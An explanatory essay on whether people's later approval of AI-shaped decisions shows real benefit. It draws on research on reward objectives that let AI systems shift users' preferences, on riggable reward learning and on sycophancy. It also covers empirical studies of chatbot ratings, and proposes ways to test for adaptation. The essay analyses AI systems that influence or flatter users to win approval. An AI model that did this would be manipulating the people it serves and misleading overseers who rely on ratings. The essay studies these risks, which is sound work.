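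Real-time reward gives Bob some protection because his first reaction counts. With one step, influencing him scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. Influencing him scores higher only when there are three or more steps. Under final reward, it scores higher even with one step, because Bob judges that step after it has changed him and scores it at +100.

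Carroll and colleagues therefore call final reward "carte blanche" for influence. Of the eight objectives they compare, they judge it the most susceptible to influence. They acknowledge that it is appealing because people's judgments generally become more refined over time, so the last one should be the best. But they object that this overlooks the system's part in producing the last judgment. They also think ordinary training on human feedback resembles final reward, since raters judge a response after reading it, and the system can use the response to flatter them or hide information. Waiting a year for the rating removes some opportunities to hide information but gives the system far longer to change the rater.

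A critic could object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure at −1,000, and then influencing him would not increase real-time reward over three steps. But the influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and each could keep exaggerating to outweigh the other. The paper compares this to strategic voting. Lowering the original Bob's scores would not fix the problem with final reward, which ignores them however low they are.

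### Making someone easier to please

Adding the two Bobs' scores assumes that a point means the same to both. Final reward makes the same assumption, even though only one Bob judges each history, because training compares histories that end with different Bobs. It will favour the history with the higher total even if that total comes from a more generous rater.

Another of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. A person has an ordinary state and an influenced state, in which she gives higher scores. In the ordinary state, she gives 5 points when the system leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. In the influenced state, she gives 25 and 20 respectively. In both states, then, she scores being left alone 5 points higher. As with Bob, each act of influence puts her in the influenced state, and each step without it returns her to the ordinary one.

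If the system leaves her alone for three steps, she gives it 15 points by any of the three methods. The paper points out that real-time reward still favours influencing her at every step but the last, which would earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points. Final reward makes the problem worse, because the system would do best to leave her alone twice and then influence her just before she gives her verdict. She would then score the whole history at 25 + 25 + 20 = 70.

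This resembles scale recalibration, except that the system caused it. Neither version of the person wanted the influence, yet the total has more than quadrupled. An assistant trained on Ruth's later ratings could do something similar by contacting her the day before the survey to ask what she is grateful for.

The company could avoid this problem by asking for comparisons. If Ruth says whether she would rather have had different advice, it doesn't matter how generously she rates things. The person in the example would reject the influence in both states. Comparisons would not help with Bob, though, because becoming a conspiracy theorist reverses his ranking.

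### When the same numbers describe a good influence

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as the first. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she values each nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she is energised and values every nudge at +100, even those she would get when tired. Over three steps, constant nudging scores −300 by her initial judgment, +100 in real time and +300 by her final judgment, the same scores as constant exposure for Bob.

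Many people would side with the energised Diana and the original Bob. But a formula that uses only the structure of the problem and the scores must treat the two cases alike, so if it allows the trainer to nudge Diana, it also allows the other system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. We could add information to the model, for example that conspiracy theories are usually false or that Diana had told the trainer in advance to ignore her complaints. Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem depends partly on what the model leaves out, but doubt that a developer could list everything relevant for a system that talks to people about any subject.

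Diana's case is somewhat troubling too. The paper notes that overriding her wish to be left alone may be paternalistic, and she might be right that she needs a rest. To tell a welcome change from an unwelcome one, a developer needs the kind of test philosophers have proposed for adaptive preferences, but those tests often conflict.

### Would it help to ask sooner or later?

Making a system plan further ahead can help as well as harm. Clickbait attracts users' attention but later makes them trust the site less. A system trained only on immediate clicks will favour it, but one trained over a longer period may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. The same argument supports asking Ruth after a year, because by then she knows whether the assistant misled her about the rent.

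Over a longer period, the gains from influencing a person also have more time to accumulate. The paper proves this for a simple case in which everything is predictable, the person has only two cognitive states, and a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the average real-time reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring behaviour always includes changing her, because the later gains outweigh any reward lost at the start. Training can therefore favour lasting changes over temporary ones. People may also come to like an outcome more when they cannot undo it.

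Suppose that Ruth would rate each month at home at 6 and each month in the city, once she had settled, at 7. If the misery of settling in lowered her ratings by a total of 24 points, real-time reward would favour the move once she had been settled for more than 24 months. That might be right if the extra point reflects a better life, but it would be wrong if she had merely started to give 7s more easily, and the proof applies in both cases.

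### Whose judgment could replace the final one?

Because a system rewarded for later approval can change the person who gives it, a developer might use the person's initial judgment instead. This protects Bob if he starts in his original state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who has unhealthy habits of thought and approves of them. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage these habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

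An assistant rewarded according to people's initial judgment can also change their preferences by satisfying them. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his initial judgment would urge him to write, and would keep urging him after he had become a poet and come to hate it.

Another option is to use the judgments that the person would have made over time if the system had left her alone. The paper calls this natural shifts reward. It weights each possible judgment by the chance that she would have held it at that point. Suppose that, without the assistant, Ruth would have a 70% chance of still preferring her home town after a year and a 30% chance of preferring city life. If she would score the move at −10 in the first case and +20 in the second, the reward is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1.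 Final reward would give +20 if the move itself had made her prefer city life.

This approach allows for some growth without rewarding the assistant for changes it caused. But the company would have to estimate what Ruth would have wanted after a year without the assistant's influence. The approach also gives no credit for helping someone develop better values than she would have reached alone, which a good teacher or therapist may do. And it fails the would-be poet, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

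Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to require that every version of the person prefers the system's behaviour to inaction, or is at least indifferent. They call this unambiguous desirability. If EU_θ(π) is the total reward that a person in state θ expects from a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the condition is:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

In one example from the literature, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all think staying undecided is the worst result. The system may therefore encourage either career, although Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher disagree about which is better.

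With Bob, the condition permits only inaction. Showing him conspiracy theories even once in three steps would lower the total his original self assigns from 30 to −80. The influenced Bob would score three steps of inaction at −300, but inaction is still permitted because the condition compares it only with itself. The condition therefore favours the status quo over the wishes of anyone who dislikes it. For the same reason, Diana's trainer could not nudge her. If Ruth would resent the move now but be delighted with it later, the assistant could not recommend it, however good the job was.

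This makes the condition safe but of little use for the decisions in which later approval is hard to interpret. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwelcome influence or is too cautious. They don't see this as a reason to give up, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

### Learning from answers that the system can affect

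So far the developer has known how each version of the person would score everything. In practice a system has to learn this from evidence, and it may be able to affect that evidence if it acts while still learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) names two properties that a learning process should have. Roughly, a process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. A process is uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts that the system's actions do not change.

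Suppose that an assistant thinks it equally likely that Ruth cares most about her career or about her friends. It could learn the answer in several ways:

| How the assistant learns | Chance that it learns "career" | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| It asks a neutral question about a settled preference | 50% | Unriggable and uninfluenceable |
| It can ask a leading question that makes most people say "career" | 80% if it asks the leading question | Riggable |
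| It can arrange to record the opposite of what she says | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |

In the last row, every answer is wrong, but each is as likely as it was with the neutral question, so the average does not reveal the error. According to the paper, a system can sometimes manipulate an unriggable process this way, by inverting it. Riggable processes are a bigger problem, because a system may even choose something certain to be worse under every reward function it considers possible, just to push its learning in a convenient direction. The generous rater was a similar case, since each version of her lost 5 points whenever the system influenced her.

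When Ruth asks for advice, the assistant's answer helps determine whether she will approve a year later, so a process that learns from her approval is influenceable. The company could instead define the target as what Ruth valued on the day she asked, which the assistant can no longer change. But then the assistant would learn nothing from what she found out about herself in the city.

Uninfluenceable processes also require the developer to make many decisions in advance. In the paper's example, a system that learns by "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". A company that wanted to learn Ruth's informed and independent opinion would have to define "informed" and "independent" before the assistant gave its advice.

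### Hindsight without a rating

A developer can also train on later reactions without asking anyone for a score. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on the messages that users send after a reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. The researchers show the model her complaint and recalculate the probability of each word in its original reply. Training then makes the model more likely to use the words whose probability rose and less likely to use those whose probability fell.

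The study used about 14,000 real conversations. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved on every reported test, including instruction-following tests, although the researchers had added no ratings. A smaller model improved on some tests and did slightly worse on difficult maths and coding questions.

"Hindsight" here means knowing the user's next message, which often corrects a misunderstanding, rather than knowing how her life went. A complaint about an answer's format is good evidence of what she wanted, and she has had little time to adapt to the wrong format.

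However, the company could apply the same calculation to later messages. If Ruth came back after a year and wrote that she was glad she had moved, a model given her message would probably assign a higher probability to its advice to take the job than it did before, and training would strengthen that advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the reward function of the user in the conversation. If Ruth's preferences changed during the year, this would most naturally be her reward function at the time she wrote back. The company would then have a version of final reward without having sent her a survey.

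### Measuring approval and maximising it

The company could use later ratings only to evaluate the assistant, not to train it. It would read them and investigate the low ones. The ratings would still be ambiguous, but the company would not be selecting for false approval.

To see the difference, recall that the overall approval rate is A = qa + (1 − q)b, where q is the share of well-served users, a is their approval rate and b is the false approval rate. Suppose again that q is 50%, a is 90% and b is 80%, so that 85% of users approve. Here are two ways in which the assistant could change:

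| Change | New approval rate |
|---|---|
| The advice gets better, and q rises from 50% to 60% | 86% |
| The advice stays the same, but b rises from 80% to 84% | 87% |

Training for approval would favour the second change. Each percentage point added to q raises approval by a − b, or 0.1 points, while each point added to b raises it by 1 − q, or 0.5 points. Raising false approval therefore increases approval five times as much per point as improving the advice.

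This depends on how well approval separates good outcomes from bad ones. If b were 30%, adding a point to q would raise approval by 0.6 points, more than adding a point to b would. Training on later approval is therefore most dangerous where approval was already weak evidence. It also matters which change is easier to make. Finding Ruth a better job may be harder than sending her a weekly message telling her how well she has settled in.

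A company that keeps ratings out of the training data can still select for false approval if it uses them to decide which version to release. Suppose it tests ten versions whose advice is equally good and whose false approval rates range from 75% to 84%. If it releases the version with the most approval, it will pick the one with the 84% rate. If it repeats this with each new batch, false approval may keep rising.

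Systems that appear only to predict approval can have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts a long-term result for each option, such as how long a user will keep watching, and shows the option with the best prediction. It does no explicit planning. But if its predictions are accurate enough and the developer keeps retraining the predictor on data from the recommender's latest version, its behaviour will approach what reinforcement learning on the long-term result would have produced. The same would be true of an assistant that chose the advice with the highest predicted approval after a year.

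They add that accurate predictions are hard to get and that users and content keep changing, so nobody knows how far real recommenders go in this direction. Each round would also be slow with a year's delay. A company in a hurry might ask Ruth after a month instead, when she would know less about the job but might already have stopped looking at flats at home.

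## What do people say afterwards about outcomes that AI systems shaped?

Ruth is invented, but many people ask AI systems for advice about work, health and relationships, and some rate the advice. Researchers have begun to study these ratings and what happens to people who follow the advice. They have mostly questioned people within minutes, days or weeks of receiving it, so their results are closer to a rating from Ruth's first month than to one from the end of her year.

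### Thumbs up in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning that users could come away with false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Language models graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for each of these risks, from none to severe.

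Severe risks were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, as when the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, though, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Severe risks to value judgments and to actions each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

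The researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it was not merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

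This doesn't show that users liked the risky part. Someone who lets the assistant write a message to her ex-husband gives up some control over what she says to him, but she also gets a well-written message, and her thumbs up may be for the writing. Nobody knows how she would have rated a reply that helped her write the message herself. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and some ratings are probably as careless as the choices of the workers who didn't notice that a researcher had swapped their answers.

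Training would not necessarily reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

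### When regret helps to define the harm

In some conversations, the user came back and described what she had done, which suggested that harm had already happened. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no cases of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who are harmed never return to tell the assistant.

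In the sample with ratings, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave a higher share of thumbs up than average, but users whose value judgments or actions seemed to have gone wrong gave a substantially lower share.

The researchers used regret as one of the signs of these harms, so the low ratings may not show that people mark an assistant down once they see that its advice has hurt them. For example, some users sent a message that the assistant had written and then said "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who say this are unlikely to click thumbs up, which is how Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings. Someone who sent a similar message, lost a friend over it and was glad would probably not have counted as harmed.

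Suppose 100 people send a message that the assistant wrote, and it harms all of them. Forty regret it and say so, and four of them (10%) click thumbs up. The other sixty think the message was fine, and 48 of them (80%) click thumbs up. The false approval rate is therefore 52%. A classifier that recognised harm only by regret would find only the forty, so the measured rate would be 10%.

The difference matters if a company uses the lower figure to interpret its other ratings. If 85% of all users approve and 90% of well-served users do, a false approval rate of 10% implies that the advice failed about 6% of users, while a rate of 52% implies about 13%.

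The high ratings for false beliefs also result partly from how adopted beliefs were identified. The signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who say this will tend to click thumbs up. However, the researchers also looked at what users did. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and the consequences included lost money and isolation. Most kept their new beliefs and did not express regret. If the classifier was right about these cases, they are real examples of approval that persisted after serious harm.

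### Advice that people followed

A company might take it as a good sign when people act on its AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether following such advice improves people's lives. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

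Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They were not measurably more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed advice that language models had rated high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Discussing a problem lowered people's well-being for a while, but by the follow-up the researchers found no difference between them and the hobby group. About a quarter of those who discussed a problem had not followed the advice, which would reduce any average benefit but not hide a large one. If following the advice raised well-being by 0.4 points, the group's average would still rise by about 0.3.

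The lack of a difference may have other explanations. Three weeks is a short time for career advice to have an effect, and a general measure of well-being may not detect the benefit of one better conversation with a manager. The talk about hobbies may also have done people some good. One comparison was more favourable to the advice. People whose model had personal information about them followed its advice slightly more often, and also reported higher well-being, than people whose model did not.

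Even so, the trial gives a company little reason to treat compliance as a sign of benefit. Ruth's decision to take the job shows that the assistant persuaded her, or that she already wanted to go.

### Regret after five days

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked people about regret, but only regret over what they had told a chatbot. The researchers asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand, and the third's had no information about them.

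After each session, people rated how competent and useful the chatbot was, how close they felt to it, and whether they would act on its advice. All four ratings rose over the five days. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points between the first session and the last. The ratings could have risen because people got used to the chatbot, but the topic also changed each day, and later topics may have suited a chatbot better.

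After the last session, people said whether they regretted sharing information about themselves, whether it had been the right decision, and whether they would do it again. Neither group with a personalised chatbot differed significantly from the group with a chatbot without personalisation. Estimated regret was 0.14 points higher on a 7-point scale in the survey group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

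The result does not show whether anyone regretted taking the advice. It is also weak evidence that sharing the information did no harm, because few consequences could have appeared within five days. People answered before the researchers explained how each chatbot used personal information, so their lack of regret was not fully informed.

People's standards had also changed by the end of the study. They found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI system, and to seek emotional support or friendship from one, than they had before the first session. Someone who would have been uneasy on Monday about telling a chatbot about her marriage might not be uneasy on Friday, even though the chatbot does the same thing with the information. If she were asked on Friday whether she regretted telling it, her answer would not show that her standards had changed.

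Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the survey group, where comfort with friends and experts held steady. If talking to the chatbot caused this, some of the chatbot's appeal came from people thinking less of the alternatives. The same could be true of the woman who came to prefer her AI companion to her friends. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how people's views would have changed without one.

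### Friendly and flattering chatbots

Attachment is a particular problem when the outcome is a relationship with the AI system itself. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of chatbots with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the trial measured users' well-being and how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot, and the relationship-seeking behaviour affected some measures of attachment. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to users' psychosocial health or well-being.

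People can also become more attached to a chatbot without liking it more. In the same trial, letting the chatbot use earlier conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend, but did not make it more appealing to them or improve their social and emotional health. A user who sees a chatbot as a friend might be sorry to lose it and say she is glad she found it. On this evidence, the company should not conclude from what she says that her life has improved, although the lack of a measured benefit does not show that the chatbot harmed her.

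A chatbot can also win approval through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Sharma and colleagues write that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Akbulut and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that longer exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

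Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister about the move, and the assistant tells her she has nothing to apologise for. She will probably approve of this at the time, and she may still approve a year later if the sisters have hardly spoken since, because she will not have seen what an apology would have done. If months of agreeable conversation with the assistant have also made her sister seem difficult, she may be even surer that the assistant was right. The experiments do not show that this happens over a year, because they measured people's intentions and satisfaction, and a person who does not intend to apologise today may still do so next month.

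### Higher ratings for the same decision

People may also approve of an adviser who made no difference to what they did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

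| Adviser | Average donation | Advisers who affirmed the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | 87% |
| Another participant | £28.30 | 47% |
| None | £30.40 | |

In the same session, people rated ChatGPT as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as better. These differences were very large, each about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But the donations did not differ significantly. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it found only weak statistical evidence that donations were the same with ChatGPT's advice as with no advice.

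There was no correct amount to give, so nobody can say whether the advice served these people, and their ratings were not necessarily mistaken. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and explained its recommendations more often, and people may reasonably value an explanation even if it doesn't change their decision. They may also have liked being agreed with. People who found their adviser more agreeable tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was human or AI. Maier and colleagues criticise Cheng's comparison of sycophancy in people and AI systems because the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where users expect argument. In Maier's study, the human advisers were ordinary participants, and ChatGPT was still more sycophantic than they were.

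This creates a problem for a company that uses hindsight feedback, even when the outcome was good. If Ruth would have taken the job anyway, her happy year in the city is no evidence that the assistant gave useful advice. But if the company asks her how the advice turned out, she will probably give the assistant some of the credit.

People can also keep trusting a poor adviser if they never find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI system and then answer those five again. In one condition, the system argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it still persuaded people 48% of the time if they had not learned the correct answers, but only 21% of the time if the researchers had revealed the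 correct answer after each conversation.

This supports asking people after they know the consequences, and so does the fall in the shoppers' ratings once they learned what they had bought. But while a researcher can reveal the answer to a reasoning question, nobody can tell Ruth how a year at home would have gone.

### The missing study

A comparison group can supply some of this missing information. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to use Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot, or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than those on the waiting list. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or stress.

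When the researchers asked what using the app was like, 58% of answers mentioned better overall well-being. Comparing students with and without the app shows how such impressions could overstate or understate its effect. Loneliness fell in both groups, though faster among students with the app, so a student who credited the app with all of her improvement would have given it too much credit. On a broad measure of flourishing, students with the app stayed level while the others declined slightly, so a student could have benefited without noticing any change in herself.

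The evidence for these benefits warrants caution. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares. The waiting-list group got no substitute activity, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from receiving attention or expecting to improve. The results also rely on students' own ratings, and an app that teaches people to notice their moods might change how they rate them.

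These studies differ in how long they followed people and in what they measured besides approval:

| Study | Last measurement | Compared with | Measured besides approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Within the conversation | The average rating | Signs of harm in the conversation |
| Maier and colleagues | Same session | A human adviser or none | Donations |
| Jones and colleagues | Same session | More accurate AI advisers | Answers to questions with known solutions |
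| Akbulut and colleagues | Fifth day | A chatbot without personal information | Comfort with asking other people for advice |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks | A conversation about hobbies | Self-reported well-being |
| Cachia and colleagues | Six weeks | A waiting list | Self-reported well-being |

None of these studies followed people for months after a decision as large as Ruth's, compared them with similar people who did not get the advice, and checked how they were doing without relying on their own ratings. Without a study that does all three, nobody can estimate how often people approve of large AI-shaped outcomes that did not serve them. The short studies can't provide that estimate, because much of the adaptation that could affect Ruth's answer takes months.

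Researchers could recruit people who already had a job offer in another city and give a random half of them an AI assistant to discuss it with, since they could not randomly assign people to move. A year later, they could compare the two groups' debts, working hours, life satisfaction and number of people they could call in an emergency. They could also ask everyone whether they were glad of their decision, and see whether the group in which more people were glad was also better off.

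Such a study might have to be very large, because many people would make the same decision with or without the assistant. If the assistant changed the decisions of 10% of its users, and made each of those people 0.5 points more satisfied on a 0-to-10 scale, the average difference between the groups would be only 0.05 points. If satisfaction varied as much as it did among the Swedish lottery players, the researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they recruited only people who were undecided, and the assistant changed the decisions of half of them, fewer than 1,000 in each group would be enough.

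## How can later approval be checked for adaptation?

Ruth rated the move 8 out of 10. The company that makes her assistant cannot tell from ratings like this, however many it has, whether the advice was good, but it could collect other evidence. If she is glad only because she gave up on going home, she should behave differently once she can go home. If she has only become more generous with her ratings, her bank balance and working hours will not have improved.

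### What each check can exclude

Random assignment is the best protection against confusing the effect of an outcome with differences among the people who chose it. Suppose an employer draws lots to decide which new staff start on the Gold insurance plan and which on Bronze, and a year later 85% of the Gold group and 60% of the Bronze group approve of their plan. People who already wanted Gold cannot explain the gap, because the draw spread them evenly between the groups. A habit of approving of whatever one has cannot explain it either, because that would have produced equal rates. But Gold might be more popular because it is better or because its name makes people feel looked after. If both groups had approved at 85%, the plans might be equally good, or the staff might have got used to whichever plan they drew. Random assignment therefore shows how much the outcome affects approval, but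 not how closely approval follows benefit.

Ruth could also write down what she wants from the move before she goes, and preferably before she talks to the assistant, which might influence her list. She might write that in a year she wants to see her sister every month, work no more than 45 hours a week, save £300 a month and have two people nearby whom she could call in an emergency. The list stops her from revising what she wanted to fit what she got. If she has seen her sister only twice that year, she has fallen short of twelve visits, even if she now uses the rating scale differently. A goal such as "a good social life" would give less protection, because she could change what she means by "good".

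If Ruth meets only one of these criteria and is still glad, the company can't conclude that the move failed her. She left choral singing off her list because she did not know she would love it. It would help if she explained why she dropped a criterion. "I found that I like having evenings to myself" sounds like learning, while "my sister stopped asking" sounds more like resignation. The criteria are also limited by the ambitions of the person who writes them, and Jayamma, for example, would not have listed promotion.

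John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The company could ask people who have lived both in Ruth's city and in a town like hers. This rules out simple ignorance of the alternative, but they may still prefer wherever they live now, as in Elster's example of city and country life. The company would therefore need people who had moved in each direction. If both groups mostly prefer the city, their present surroundings can't explain the agreement. If each group prefers its present home, they may have adapted, or they may have found the place that suits them. People who tried the city and went back are a biased sample, because those who disliked it are more likely to have left.

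Ruth would find it harder to answer out of politeness if the offer to switch were real. The company could persuade her old employer to offer her job back and pay for the removal van. A refusal would count against sour grapes and resignation, but not against attachment to friends such as Marta. Going home now also differs from never having left, since her friends there have got used to her absence. She might also refuse out of inertia, which the company could reduce by asking her to choose between the two cities, with neither as the default.

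If Ruth accepts the offer, her choice is better evidence than a refusal would have been, because she would be acting against habit, attachment and the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. But the company should not announce the offer in advance. In the photography experiment, students who knew they could swap their print ended up liking it less, so knowing from the start that she can go home may change how Ruth experiences the year.

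The company could instead tell Ruth how the assistant influenced her and ask again. Perhaps the assistant put the salary in its first sentence and the rents in its last because users were then more likely to accept. If her rating falls from 8 to 5, part of it may have depended on her not knowing this. If it stays at 8, the influence no longer depends on being hidden, as Colburn's test requires. Some people lower a rating just because they are asked twice, so the company should send other users a neutral message, ask them again, and compare the changes. It should also ask about the city and the assistant separately, because Ruth may be angry with the company and still like where she lives. Even if her rating stays at 8, she might have found new reasons for her preference, or influences the company doesn't know about might have affected it.

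Some measures don't rely on Ruth's approval at all, such as her income after rent, hours worked, sleep, blood pressure, qualifications and the number of jobs she could get. She can't increase her savings by talking herself into liking the city. If these measures improve by more than they do for similar people who stayed at home, neither rationalisation nor scale recalibration can fully explain her approval. But the measures don't show how much each gain matters to her, and they may miss what matters most, such as the choir. They also stay independent only while the company keeps them out of training, because an assistant rewarded for raising incomes would learn to recommend well-paid jobs even to people who would rather be home by six.

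### Has the rating scale moved?

Survey researchers have two ways of looking for scale recalibration directly. One is to ask people to rate short descriptions of imaginary lives, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale as their own. Suppose Ruth rates two of these before the move and again a year later:

| Life that Ruth rates from 0 to 10 | Before the move | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Clara likes her job, saves a little each month and sees close friends every week | 8 | 10 |
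| Anna likes her job but has nobody nearby to call in an emergency | 4 | 6 |
| Ruth's own life | 7 | 8 |

Clara's and Anna's lives are the same on both occasions, yet each one's rating has risen by two points. If Ruth has become two points more generous in general, her 8 equals a 6 on her old scale, and her life has got slightly worse by her earlier standards.

This correction requires Ruth to judge Anna's life by the same standard as her own, and to see Anna's life the same way both times. Adaptation could prevent the second. After a year of evenings alone, Ruth may sincerely think that having nobody to call matters less than she used to believe. She would then rate Anna's life higher because her opinion of such a life had changed. A researcher who subtracted two points would be mistaking this new opinion for a new use of the scale, whether Ruth had formed it through learning or resignation.

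In the other method, the then-test, people rate their earlier life again by the standards they use now. Ruth originally gave her life at home a 7. If she now gives that period a 9, the researcher infers that she has become two points more generous. Comparing the 9 with her present rating of 8 removes the change in standards and shows a loss of one point, which agrees with the result from the vignettes.

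The then-test depends on memory, which can be distorted by the wish to have chosen well. Suppose Ruth now gives her life at home a 5. The same subtraction shows a gain of three points. She may have become a stricter judge, or she may be remembering her old life as worse than it was so that she can feel better about leaving. In the second case, sour grapes would be mistaken for evidence of improvement. A researcher could look for this by asking about facts that can be checked, such as how often Ruth used to see her friends, and comparing her answer with an old calendar. If Ruth remembers seeing them once a month when it was once a week, her 5 deserves little trust. An accurate answer would be reassuring but not conclusive, because she could remember every dinner and still misremember how much she enjoyed them.

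### A study of people like Ruth

Researchers can't order people to move, but they could vary at random what the assistant recommends.

Researchers might recruit 12,000 people who have a job offer in another city, are still undecided, and would normally be advised by the assistant to accept. Everyone would get the same accurate information about pay, hours, rents and travel. The assistant would then recommend the job to a random half and make no recommendation to the others. If 60% of the advised group and 40% of the other group moved, the recommendation would have caused about a fifth of the people who received it to move.

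The study would need four rounds of questions:

- Before the first conversation, everyone writes down their criteria, rates their life and the vignettes, and agrees to let the researchers see payroll and health records.
- After a month, everyone reports what they decided and how glad they are, before they have had much time to adapt.
- After a year, everyone says how satisfied they are with their life, whether they are glad of their decision and why. They then rate the vignettes and their earlier life, and review their criteria. The researchers also ask about hours, sleep, savings, job options and people nearby whom they could call in an emergency. At the end, they tell a random half of both groups how the assistant chose what to emphasise, and ask everyone again whether they are glad.
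- After two years, the researchers repeat the main questions. They then offer paid help with switching, to people who moved and want to go back and to people who stayed and now want to go.

They would compare everyone in the advised group with everyone in the other, including those who ignored the advice. To estimate the effect of moving on the people whom the recommendation tipped, they would divide the difference between the groups by 0.2:

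effect of moving = (advised average − unadvised average) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40)

This calculation assumes that nobody stayed at home because the assistant told them to go, and that the recommendation affects a result only by getting people to move. The second assumption is reasonable for savings but doubtful for gladness, because someone who would have moved anyway may feel surer about it if an assistant agreed. The researchers should therefore compare gladness between the groups without dividing. With 6,000 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise in life satisfaction among the people who moved because of the recommendation, and a lower chance if some participants dropped out.

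Here are four results they might get after two years:

| Glad of their decision, advised and unadvised | Other measures in the advised group | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 88% and 82% | Better savings and sleep, as many people to call | The moves helped, and approval agrees |
| 88% and 82% | Worse savings and sleep, fewer people to call | The moves did harm, and approval points the wrong way |
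| 85% and 85% | Better savings and sleep, as many people to call | The moves helped, but approval did not register it |
| 85% and 85% | Savings no better, worse sleep, fewer people to call | The moves did harm, but approval did not register it |

A company that looked only at approval would treat the last two rows as the same, and could miss a large difference. Suppose that in the last row 74% of the advised group and 82% of the others have someone to call. The gap is 8 points between the groups as a whole, but 40 points among the people whose decision the advice changed. If 90% of them would have had someone to call if they had stayed home, only 50% do now.

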